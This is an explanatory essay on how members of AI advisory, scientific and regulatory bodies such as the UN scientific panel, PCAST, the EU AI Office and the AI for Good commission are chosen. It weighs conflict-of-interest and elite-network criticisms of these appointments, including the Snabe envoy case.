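# Who should sit on the committees that govern advanced AI, and the criticism that they are drawn from elite networks

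## What AI committees do and how their members are chosen

Governments and international organisations have created panels, councils and commissions to study, advise on or regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and people disagree about who should sit on them. On 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) released the first report on AI by its panel of 40 scientists and other experts, and the panel presented it to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The AI for Good Global Commission first met there on 8 July. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that the UN and its telecommunication agency, the ITU, had convened the commission, with Rwanda's President, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as co-chairs.

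Some critics say the members of AI committees come from a small circle of people who share company boards, funders and private forums. These ties are not evidence of misconduct, and whether they matter depends first on what the committee does.

### What each kind of body produces, and whom it binds

A scientific assessment panel summarises research for policymakers and neither recommends nor decides policy. The UN panel is one example. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks it for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The report is not binding, but a badly chosen member could still do harm through what the summary leaves out or plays down. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel stresses that all member states receive the assessments at the same time. This is fair to poorer countries, but it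 also means that a slanted chapter would reach every government at once.

An advisory council recommends policy to a government, which can ignore the advice. Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, launched one, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, in October 2026. According to the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the council's members come from the public and private sectors and advise on goals that include faster adoption of AI and "fostering national champions". A member whose company hoped to become a national champion could tilt the recommendations in the company's favour, and a minister without their own experts might not notice.

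A decision-making body, such as a regulator, issues rulings that bind companies or people. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had this power over the makers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Because such rulings are binding, a biased decision-maker could use them to spare one company or burden its rival.

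An elite forum, such as the Bilderberg Meeting, is a gathering of political, business and other leaders invited by its hosts. Guests talk and get to know one another, but the forum makes no binding decisions. Any harm is indirect, in that a guest may win over an official in private, where nobody who disagrees can reply.

A body's title is a poor guide to its type. Of the four bodies linked to the European Union's AI Act, only the AI Office has enforcement powers, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The AI Board, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel all advise. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The UN's scientific panel has a different job, because the UN separates assessment from policy advice. A temporary body that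 advised the Secretary-General on policy in 2023 and 2024 proposed creating a separate panel for scientific assessment.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had made a similar distinction. They proposed one international commission to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and another organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They expected that the commission would have to resist politicisation, while the standard-setter would struggle to keep pace with the technology and persuade states to take part. Someone well suited to the commission could therefore be a poor choice for the standard-setter.

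### The routes to a seat, and who controls them

The simplest method is for a leader to appoint members. The US President picks the members of his science council this way, and the Governor of Vermont fills one seat on that state's AI council.

Where governments nominate committee members, each government fills only its own seat. Under *Article 65* of the AI Act, which sets up the EU's AI Board, each member state designates one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The state chooses the person, but must pick someone with the competence and the powers at home to do the board's work.

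Anyone can apply through an open call, but whoever writes the criteria and chooses among the applicants controls who is selected. The UN took applications for its scientific panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, so roughly one applicant in 65 was successful. The success rate was much higher for the EU's Advisory Forum, which brings outside interests into the running of the AI Act. The Commission chose 174 members from just over 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*.

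The forum also shows how much discretion a call leaves to its organiser. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Commission appoints the members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL, a non-profit with a seat on the forum, objects in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that only 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profits. That count alone does not prove an imbalance, since the other 138 may include universities and other non-commercial bodies. ECNL also complains that the Commission finished its selection nine months after the call had closed, so the forum did not exist while officials were drafting guidelines in the first half of 2026.

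A fourth route is to let an organisation choose the member. Lawmakers decide which organisations get a seat, and each organisation decides whom to send. Five bodies hold permanent places on the EU forum, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards organisations. Vermont also used this method in May 2026, when the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) transferred the power to fill the council's seat for ethics and human rights from the Governor to the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. The act also gave new seats to the doctors' society and the teachers' union, and it gave the Governor a different seat to fill, for a member with "relevant knowledge and expertise".

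AI committees commonly hold elections, but mostly to choose a chair. On 16 November 2026, the members of the EU forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital-rights organisation to represent non-commercial views and one from an AI analytics company to represent commercial ones (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The UN panel's members also elected their own co-chairs. In both cases, someone else had chosen the members who voted.

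The last route is sortition, in which members are chosen by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. The organisers still have a good deal of control, since they define the pool, set the quotas for traits such as age or region, and frame the question the group will discuss.

### Competence, independence and representation

Arguments about membership often conflate whether members are competent, whether they are independent, and whether they represent anyone. An engineer at an AI company may understand its models better than any outsider but draw a salary that depends on them, while a retired judge may have no tie to the industry but be unable to follow a dispute about how to test a model. Neither the engineer's expertise nor the judge's independence makes them a representative of anyone.

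The UN's rules for its panel address all three. Candidates need "outstanding expertise", they must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. But members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN states explicitly that the panel does not represent any country or group of countries. A Brazilian member, for example, would broaden the panel's range of experience but would have no mandate from Brazil.

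Officials have worked out the question of independence in the most detail. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias a member's judgement. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) extended the term to any interest that others might reasonably perceive as compromising. Under those rules, applicants for an independent seat had to declare their interests. Officials then weighed the nature and size of each interest and how far it might influence the person's advice, so declaring one did not in itself disqualify an applicant. If they found a conflict, they could reject the applicant or restrict the person's role, for instance by excluding them from drafting or voting. Restricting a role in this way is a form of recusal, a member's withdrawal from a matter in which they have an interest.

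As a third remedy, the Commission could move the applicant to a seat for people who openly represent an interest shared by several organisations. A tie that counts against an independent expert is close to a qualification for a representative, so it makes little sense to object to someone's ties without knowing which kind of seat they hold.

The EU set a stricter rule for its AI Scientific Panel. During the term of office, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider, according to the text quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The rule does not cover past jobs, shared funders or friendships.

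Capture means that a whole public body is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to oversee or assess. It is much harder to establish than a conflict of interest, which members can declare on a form. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* described critics' worry that companies had too much influence at the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Part of the evidence was that the official programme used the phrase "frontier AI", which echoed the name of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Similar wording is weak evidence of capture. A stronger case would show that the companies' influence changed a decision, and the members' declared interests cannot establish that by themselves.

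### What it means to represent someone

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* matches each with a question. Authorisation concerns how a person came to hold the position. Accountability concerns who can demand an explanation from the person or penalise them. Resemblance, which theorists call descriptive representation, concerns whether the person shares traits or experiences with the people they represent. Acting for others concerns whether the person's actions serve those people's interests. Symbolic representation concerns whether those people accept the person as standing for them.

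Vermont's council advises the state's Division of Artificial Intelligence on the systems that state government builds, buys or uses. The statute that governs it, the Vermont General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council*, lists 16 seats.

The Vermont statute sets out who has the authority to fill each seat. Nine seats go to state officials or their delegates, including the elected Attorney General and Treasurer. The Chief Justice and the Governor fill one each. Five belong to private organisations: the American Civil Liberties Union, an academy of scientists and engineers, and groups representing social workers, doctors and teachers. The statute reserves no seat for an AI company or for a resident whose benefits claim a state system might process.

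Accountability is weaker. The statute sets no term for members and no procedure for removing one. The council as a whole does answer to the legislature. It must submit a written report by 15 January 2027, and it will cease to exist on 30 June 2030, with all 16 members losing their seats, unless legislators extend it.

As for how closely the council should resemble Vermont's population, legislators asked only for "diverse backgrounds". The list in *AI Council Update* (Davis and Raiche, 2025) shows that nine of the council's ten seats were filled in September 2025, and that six of those nine belonged to state offices. The members were mostly senior officials, with a few outside professionals. The seats that legislators added in 2026 bring in medicine and teaching, which makes the council more varied but still not very similar to the state's population.

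Acting for others is the hardest sense to pin down. The social workers' director told legislators that whoever took the association's seat could draw on the experience of about 450 members (hearing transcript, Golden Dome VT, 2026). That is an offer to consult the members, but the seat is for someone versed in ethics and human rights, and the law doesn't say whether its holder should act for social workers, their clients or Vermonters in general. The ambiguity is sharper for the doctors' seat, because the council's report must cover the use of generative AI by regulated professions, so the medical society's appointee will help write advice on rules for the society's own members. An independent expert would have to declare and manage that as a conflict of interest, whereas if the appointee is there to represent doctors, it is the reason for the seat.

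The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two models of representation. Under the sanctions model, the people who appoint a representative assume that his or her interests differ from theirs, so they monitor and penalise. Under the selection model, they try to find someone who already wants what they want, and afterwards they expect explanations more than they threaten removal. She thinks every real arrangement mixes the two. The UN panel relies mostly on selection. Its members serve three-year terms and its co-chairs take questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, but these sanctions are light, so most of the safeguard lies in the original choice of members.

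### Five views of who should sit

There are five views on that choice. One is that company leaders and investors belong on these committees, because they know what the technology can do and control the resources to change its course. A second is that governments should stop drawing members from elite networks, whose shared boards, funders and forums narrow the advice and favour the industry. Others would give the seats to independent scientists, because the work needs experts with no commercial stake. Advocates for affected groups and poorer countries want seats for the people who will live with the consequences and have had little say. The fifth view is that elected governments and ordinary citizens chosen by lottery should have authority over AI, because only the public can authorise decisions made in its name.

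## The case for seating company leaders and investors

AI companies usually know what a new model can do and what it costs to run before anyone in government does. Supporters of seating company leaders and investors argue that a committee without them has to rely on second-hand information. They add that companies will have to carry out much of what a committee proposes, and that a sensible-looking proposal can fail because nobody on the committee knew it was unworkable.

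When the AI for Good Global Commission launched, its co-chair President Kagame said, "Neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver what is expected," according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). His co-chair, Benioff, told Axios that the members would be "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities".

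The White House has given a different reason for consulting such people. In the order setting up his science council, President Trump called technological dominance "a national security imperative", as Goldman reported in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026). If the aim is to stay ahead of rival countries, it makes sense to ask the people who run the leading companies what is slowing them down. A government whose main aim was to protect workers or children would have less reason to consult them first.

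Trump's officials have often gone further and argued that the leading AI companies can police themselves, as Gold wrote in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the case for seats, because a committee would have little to advise on if companies could police themselves.

Investors have a weaker claim to technical knowledge because they don't build the models, but they see the plans of many start-ups and decide which to fund. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has at least 125 AI companies in its active portfolio, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a critical account by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the US government. Few officials can have seen inside so many AI businesses. But the portfolio also gives the firm's partners a financial interest in almost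 any AI policy.

### The President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an advisory council of unpaid experts from outside the federal government. Trump set up the present one in January 2025 and named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026. Their positions, mostly as Taylor gave them in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), were:

| Member | Position |
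|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google and former president of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former chief executive of Oracle (software and cloud computing) |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of Dell Technologies (computers and servers) |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive of Oklo (nuclear power) |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up |
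| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle |
| David Friedberg | Investor and former chief executive of the Climate Corporation (agricultural technology) |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia (AI chips) |
| John Martinis | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (fusion energy) |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of AMD (chips) |
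| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook |

Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, was the only university researcher. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's "AI and crypto czar", and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The order allows up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more.

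Of the 30 members of President Biden's council, 20 belonged to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which elect distinguished researchers and engineers, and 14 were women, as Rock-Torcivia reported in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (2026). Trump's first 13 members included two women. Academy membership indicates professional distinction but not independence from industry, since the National Academy of Engineering has also elected Brin, Huang and Su.

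Taylor found that eight of the 15 people who served on PCAST in Trump's first term were university scientists. Of the seven from industry, two were chief executives and five were heads of research or chief technology officers. Councils under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden had a similar mix. Companies have therefore long had seats on PCAST, but their share of the seats and the rank of the people who filled them changed in 2026. A head of research can explain how a model works, often better than the chief executive can. The chief executive's advantage is the power to commit the company's money and staff, which matters less on a council that only gives advice.

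Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* carried three assessments of the members' expertise. "Not a single biologist," wrote Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, who thought the gap left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. But Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, praised Su and Martinis as outstanding in science and technology. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, saw the membership as a guide to the President's priorities, with expertise "narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion". If Evans is right, the executives know a great deal about the subjects the President had already chosen, but that fits poorly with the order's requirement, quoted in AERA's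 *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, that members have "diverse perspectives and expertise".

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, was more critical. "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest," she said in a statement that Rock-Torcivia quoted. Her remark about credentials is too sweeping, given the members' doctorates and Nobel Prize, but the conflicts are easier to document. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) traced every member's financial interest in AI. For example, Dell's company had more than $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers, and Oracle, the only company with two seats, had an AI infrastructure partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years.

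None of this shows that anyone has given biased advice. The Revolving Door Project predicted that the council would favour policies that raise its members' profits, but it based this on who the members were, not on anything they had recommended. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether the council ever recommends a policy that costs its members' companies money.

### Whether advisers have power

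Defenders of such councils can reply that advisers do not make decisions, which is legally correct. Most of PCAST's work happens in subcommittees, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports, according to Scientific American. This makes it harder for members to add favours for their companies to the text, but it also weakens the case for seating executives, because much of the expertise comes from the staff.

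Other people hold the formal power over AI policy. In June 2026, the leading figures included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By then, Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement. Wiles had coordinated the departments' work on AI for eight months but has since left her post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October, Trump named his national intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, as AI czar and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

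But advisers can influence a decision without making it. Deborah Stine, who worked on the staff of Obama's council, said in remarks quoted by Rock-Torcivia that a seat can bring "direct access and influence at the highest levels". An episode in 2026 at first seems to support her claim. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Trump postponed an executive order on AI after speaking with Zuckerberg, Sacks and Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

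He may already have held that view, so the timing does not prove that the calls changed his mind. The calls may also have had little to do with PCAST, since Musk got his without being among the first 13 members. Huang had good access months before his appointment. According to the Revolving Door Project, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Lutnick had invited him to call whenever he needed to reach the President or the administration, and that officials were "always available" when he did. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) records that an order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models did follow in June.

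So the defence is correct about authority but does not settle the question of influence. The heads of the largest companies can reach a president without a seat on PCAST, but a seat gives their views official standing. A view that Zuckerberg gives by telephone is plainly that of Meta's chief executive, whereas the same view in a PCAST report reaches the public as the advice of the President's science council. Officials then have to notice any slant, and they need their own technical staff to do so. Axios reported in June that the administration was losing that kind of expertise as people left.

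### The AI for Good Global Commission

The AI for Good Global Commission, which Kagame and Benioff lead, advises no particular government and has no power to bind anyone. The ITU provides the secretariat, and its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. The commission's *Strategic Overview* states that its purpose is to find "practical pathways" to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability.

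Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists 44 founding members. Judging by their listed posts, 27 come from companies, including two investment firms, and one more heads the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. Eight hold office in national governments, among them the presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland. Six lead or represent international organisations, and two come from non-profits. No member's listed post is at a university, a trade union or a consumer group. Benioff's promise of people who "represent communities" therefore depends mainly on the politicians. The balance may shift, as the commission has said more members will join.

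Of the companies on the commission, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Cohere build advanced models, while the drug company Pfizer, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the delivery company FedEx are there as users of the technology. Vodafone, Orange and the African operator MTN are among those that run telephone and internet networks. The case for company members is strongest for the network operators, because one of the commission's aims is to bring AI to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and governments will find that hard to do without the companies that own the cables and masts. Axios thought the commission might have the most luck with this goal, but doubted that its members could agree on much where countries' rules diverge.

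Kagame and Benioff cite the Broadband Commission as a precedent. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, launched it in 2010, and Kagame has co-chaired it ever since. According to allAfrica, he credits it with results because every continent has become better connected. Connectivity did grow, but operators had a commercial reason to sign up customers anyway, so the growth does not show how much the commission contributed.

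The AI commission's remit also includes subjects on which its members have commercial conflicts of interest. It is to consider how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development, and how reliance on generative AI might affect young people's judgement and learning. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply or own a large part of the world's AI computing power. They know more about its concentration than almost anyone, but would also lose the most from a recommendation to break it up.

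Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives" and warned that it might meet a backlash, citing polls showing little public confidence in large technology companies. Public distrust could make the members' advice harder to act on, though it does not make the advice wrong. The same article quoted a deeper objection from Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Speaking about the panel's report, not the commission, she said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". If she is right, governments still need the companies' cooperation but cannot count on getting it by inviting them to take part.

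At the first meeting, commissioners called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). These are aims rather than commitments. There was also a new group that week to work on digital identity and accountability for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but the ITU credited it to its wider AI for Good programme, not to the commission.

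### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The United States had already tried seating company leaders on a board with their critics. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Huang and Su, who now sit on PCAST. The heads of Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental Petroleum joined as operators of infrastructure. The other nine members were civil rights leaders, researchers and public officials, including the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

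In November 2024, the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, model developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Everything in it was voluntary, which gave the department a good reason to have company leaders on the board, because a chief executive who has helped write promises will find it harder to disown them.

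Nobody had much time to see whether the companies would keep them. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board had lasted less than nine months, too short to show whether its mixed membership produced better advice than a council made up almost entirely of executives.

### A seat or a hearing

A committee can draw on a company's knowledge by calling it as a witness, without giving it a vote. A witness gives evidence and answers questions, while a member also helps choose the questions, hears the other witnesses, sees the drafts and has a say in the final text. Arguments for including companies often treat the two roles as one.

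Company leaders can tell a committee most of what they know by appearing as witnesses. Amazon, for example, did not need a committee seat to take concerns about safety issues at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Bessent, as Axios reported it did. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so officials had reason to think its warning was both well informed and self-interested. They could weigh it accordingly, which would have been harder if the warning had come as the finding of an official committee on which Amazon sat. The power to demand documents and access to models, which the EU's AI Office has, gives a regulator an even stronger alternative to offering seats.

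Supporters of seats rightly reply that a witness can answer only the questions the committee thinks to ask, whereas a member can spot a false assumption in a draft before it does harm. But a committee could get much of this benefit by sending its drafts to several companies and publishing their comments. A seat also does not guarantee candour. Huang and Su run competing chip companies, so neither has much reason to reveal plans in a meeting the other attends. Each might tell officials more in a private hearing.

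The feasibility argument also supports consulting companies more than it supports giving them seats. A company that would bear the cost of a rule is well placed to say whether the rule can work, but it benefits if the committee mistakes an expensive rule for an impossible one. The committee can check the company's claim by asking a rival, an engineer who has left the industry, or its own staff. It can do this more freely when the person who made the claim is not a fellow member who will help approve the final text.

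Cooperation is the part of the case that does support a seat, if the committee's job is to agree on things its members will then do. A plan to connect poor regions needs someone who can commit Vodafone or MTN to building the network, and a witness who only gives evidence makes no such commitment. This argument works only if the relevant companies are members, and both current bodies lack some of them. The AI for Good commission's founding list includes nobody from OpenAI or Meta, and PCAST's first 13 members included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The argument does not extend to a regulator, because a company has to obey a binding rule whether or not its chief executive helped to write it.

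Investors can also claim a seat when a committee is trying to raise money, because they can pledge some themselves. On other committees, they mainly offer knowledge of the market, which they can provide as witnesses rather than members.

Because PCAST asks its members only for advice, the chief executives' power to commit their companies is of little use to it. Their knowledge would justify regular hearings, or a few seats for heads of research like those earlier presidents appointed, but not giving executives and investors 12 of the first 13 places.

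## The case against drawing members from elite networks

Replacing PCAST's executives with people who own no shares in AI companies would remove most of the council's financial conflicts of interest, but it would not satisfy critics of elite networks. They think a committee can be one-sided even if nobody on it stands to make money from its advice. Their argument has four steps:

1. A small number of people hold overlapping posts on company boards, in government, at foundations and in private forums.
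2. People who keep meeting in these places come to share assumptions and feel obliged to one another.
3. Officials who fill committees choose people they know, or people their acquaintances recommend.
4. Committees therefore hear one outlook, even when no member has a direct financial conflict.

The usual safeguards against conflicts of interest would not catch beliefs that members share and have never had reason to question. A declaration of interests covers jobs and shareholdings, not beliefs. Recusal doesn't help either, because members cannot withdraw from every subject on which they think alike.

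Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Two people who sit on the same board may disagree about regulation, and an official may pick two acquaintances because they disagree. The argument depends largely on whether some mechanism makes a narrowing of views likely.

### How a network could narrow advice

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the biggest decisions in the United States had passed to the people at the top of the large corporations, the military and the federal government. They had similar backgrounds and moved between these institutions during their careers, so a general might join a company board and a corporate lawyer might run a government department. Someone who expects to make such a move has reason to stay on good terms with all sides. Mills did not think the elite was carrying out a plot. In a passage quoted by The Wire, he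 warned against the view "of all history as conspiracy or of all history as drift".

Another American sociologist, G. William Domhoff, said more than Mills about how an idea becomes policy. In *Who Rules America?* (1967) and later books, he described a "policy-planning network". Corporations and wealthy families give money to foundations, which fund think tanks and university research. Discussion groups such as the Council on Foreign Relations then bring the researchers together with executives and officials. When a government wants a policy, people in the network have a report ready and can suggest others who know the subject. The discussion groups also influence appointments, since an official with a post to fill will remember a speaker who impressed them. This would produce narrow appointments even without favouritism, because the official sincerely picks the best person they have heard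 but has heard only some of the candidates.

It is harder to observe what happens to people once they join a network. *Shaping Global Political Realities* (Richardson, Kakabadse and Kakabadse, 2012) draws on interviews with people who had attended the Bilderberg Meeting. Its steering committee chooses the guests and drops those it finds "dull". Newcomers must "sing for their supper" by contributing something impressive. They work out which ideas the established members respect and then, mostly without noticing, adjust their own. One attendee insisted that he had always been his own man, but added that "if it's snowing outside you cannot have summer inside". A long-standing member of the steering committee said the debate was "never heated", and that guests who disagreed would probably go out muttering.

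These interviews are good evidence of how guests behave at the meeting, but weaker evidence that the meeting changes their minds, because nobody recorded their views before they first attended. Richardson and colleagues also treat the lack of open conflict as a sign that power is at work, which makes their theory hard to disprove, since open conflict would hardly count against it either. One guest told them that he had got little out of the meeting and wouldn't mind never going back. They read this as defensiveness, but he may have been right. They themselves describe the influence of such networks as "extremely soft, at times imperceptible, and rarely absolute".

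In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement above a realistic look at the options. They keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for consent and discourage anyone who objects. His best-known example was President Kennedy's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. A 2016 article in The Conversation applied the idea to Bilderberg, arguing that its participants reinforced one another's assumptions about the best economic and political order.

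Janis's work also complicates the case against elite networks. He contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy had many of the same advisers but they debated the options properly. Kennedy had changed the procedure by staying away from some meetings, bringing in outsiders and having the advisers work in separate groups. If Janis was right, a committee from one social circle can still give good advice when its chair makes disagreement easy, although a chair from the same circle may not see the need to do so.

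### A company chairman as the Commission's adviser

The most visible ties are through company boards. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial AI, to advise its President, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company, and used to run the software company SAP. He was also on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, and on an advisory board at Google Cloud. Each of these posts creates an interlock, a link between two organisations that share a member.

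The European Commission said in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that Snabe had expertise "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". He would serve unpaid until 31 March 2027 and suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, but he remained chair of Siemens. The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest before appointing him and found none.

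Siemens was the main reason for the objections. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that the company had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules weeks earlier. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on those rules, complained that companies like Siemens "now get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". Her complaint overstates the power of the envoy, who advises the Commission but does not make its decisions.

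Four campaign groups set out a fuller case in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026). They quoted the Commission's rule that a special adviser's duties must not conflict with their outside activities. They put Siemens's annual EU lobbying budget at €3.5 million or more. They also pointed to two further board seats that the announcement had not mentioned, one at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and one at Temasek, an investment company with holdings in Nvidia, Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba. Finally, they cited financial filings showing that Snabe owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million, a financial interest that suspending a board role would not remove.

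The Commission said in its defence that the envoy would have nothing to do with regulation. "The special adviser that was appointed is there for the other side," said its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as quoted in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Another spokesman, Balázs Ujvári, promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but would not describe them, citing "data protection reasons" (Cuomo, 2026, *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special envoy...*). The Commission could surely have named the subjects Snabe must avoid without publishing anything private. As long as the safeguards are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether he is following them.

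Snabe's role also mixed innovation with regulation from the start. In its announcement, the Commission asked him to help ensure "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework". His blueprint, delivered on 30 November, listed "simplified rules" among four things that would speed up progress, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

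Other parts of the blueprint also fit Snabe's outside interests. Advanced manufacturing, which is Siemens's business, is one of six priority sectors. The blueprint also proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent, which would require more data centres of the kind that Bloom Energy supplies. But a report on industrial AI could hardly leave out manufacturing, and the Commission was already planning more computing capacity when it appointed him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* that in September he advised commissioners to use AI to raise productivity instead of trying to match American and Chinese models. That would suit a company that sells AI to factories, but someone with no financial stake could reasonably give the same advice. The match between his interests and his recommendations is a reason to look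 closely at how he reached them, but it is not evidence that he acted improperly.

The campaign groups got no answer to their letter. On 10 September, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). The case covers both the handling of conflicts of interest and a possible lack of transparency (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). Opening an inquiry is not a finding against the Commission or Snabe.

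The Ombudsman had already found in 2015 that the Commission failed to deal with concerns about conflicts of interest when it made the German politician Edmund Stoiber a special adviser, as Bertuzzi recalled. A year later, the Ombudsman began a wider inquiry into how the Commission vetted its special advisers, who then numbered about 40, according to EUbusiness' *EU advisers under scrutiny* (2016). Another complaint about a special adviser followed in 2021. Ten years of similar complaints suggest a weakness in the Commission's procedure more than a problem with one businessman.

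Most of the dispute over Snabe concerns direct financial interests, which ordinary conflict-of-interest rules already cover. How the Commission found him is more relevant to the criticism of elite networks. Its announcement compared his expertise with that of its own staff, which explains why it wanted an outsider but not why it chose him. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the selection procedure. They also argued that one established company could not represent all of European industry, including start-ups, workers and consumers, an objection that would still apply if Snabe sold all his shares.

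### From government to AI companies

Moving between public office and industry also creates ties. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reported that the Commission had set conditions for the period after Snabe's term, when he could return to business. British rules are meant to manage the same risk for former ministers.

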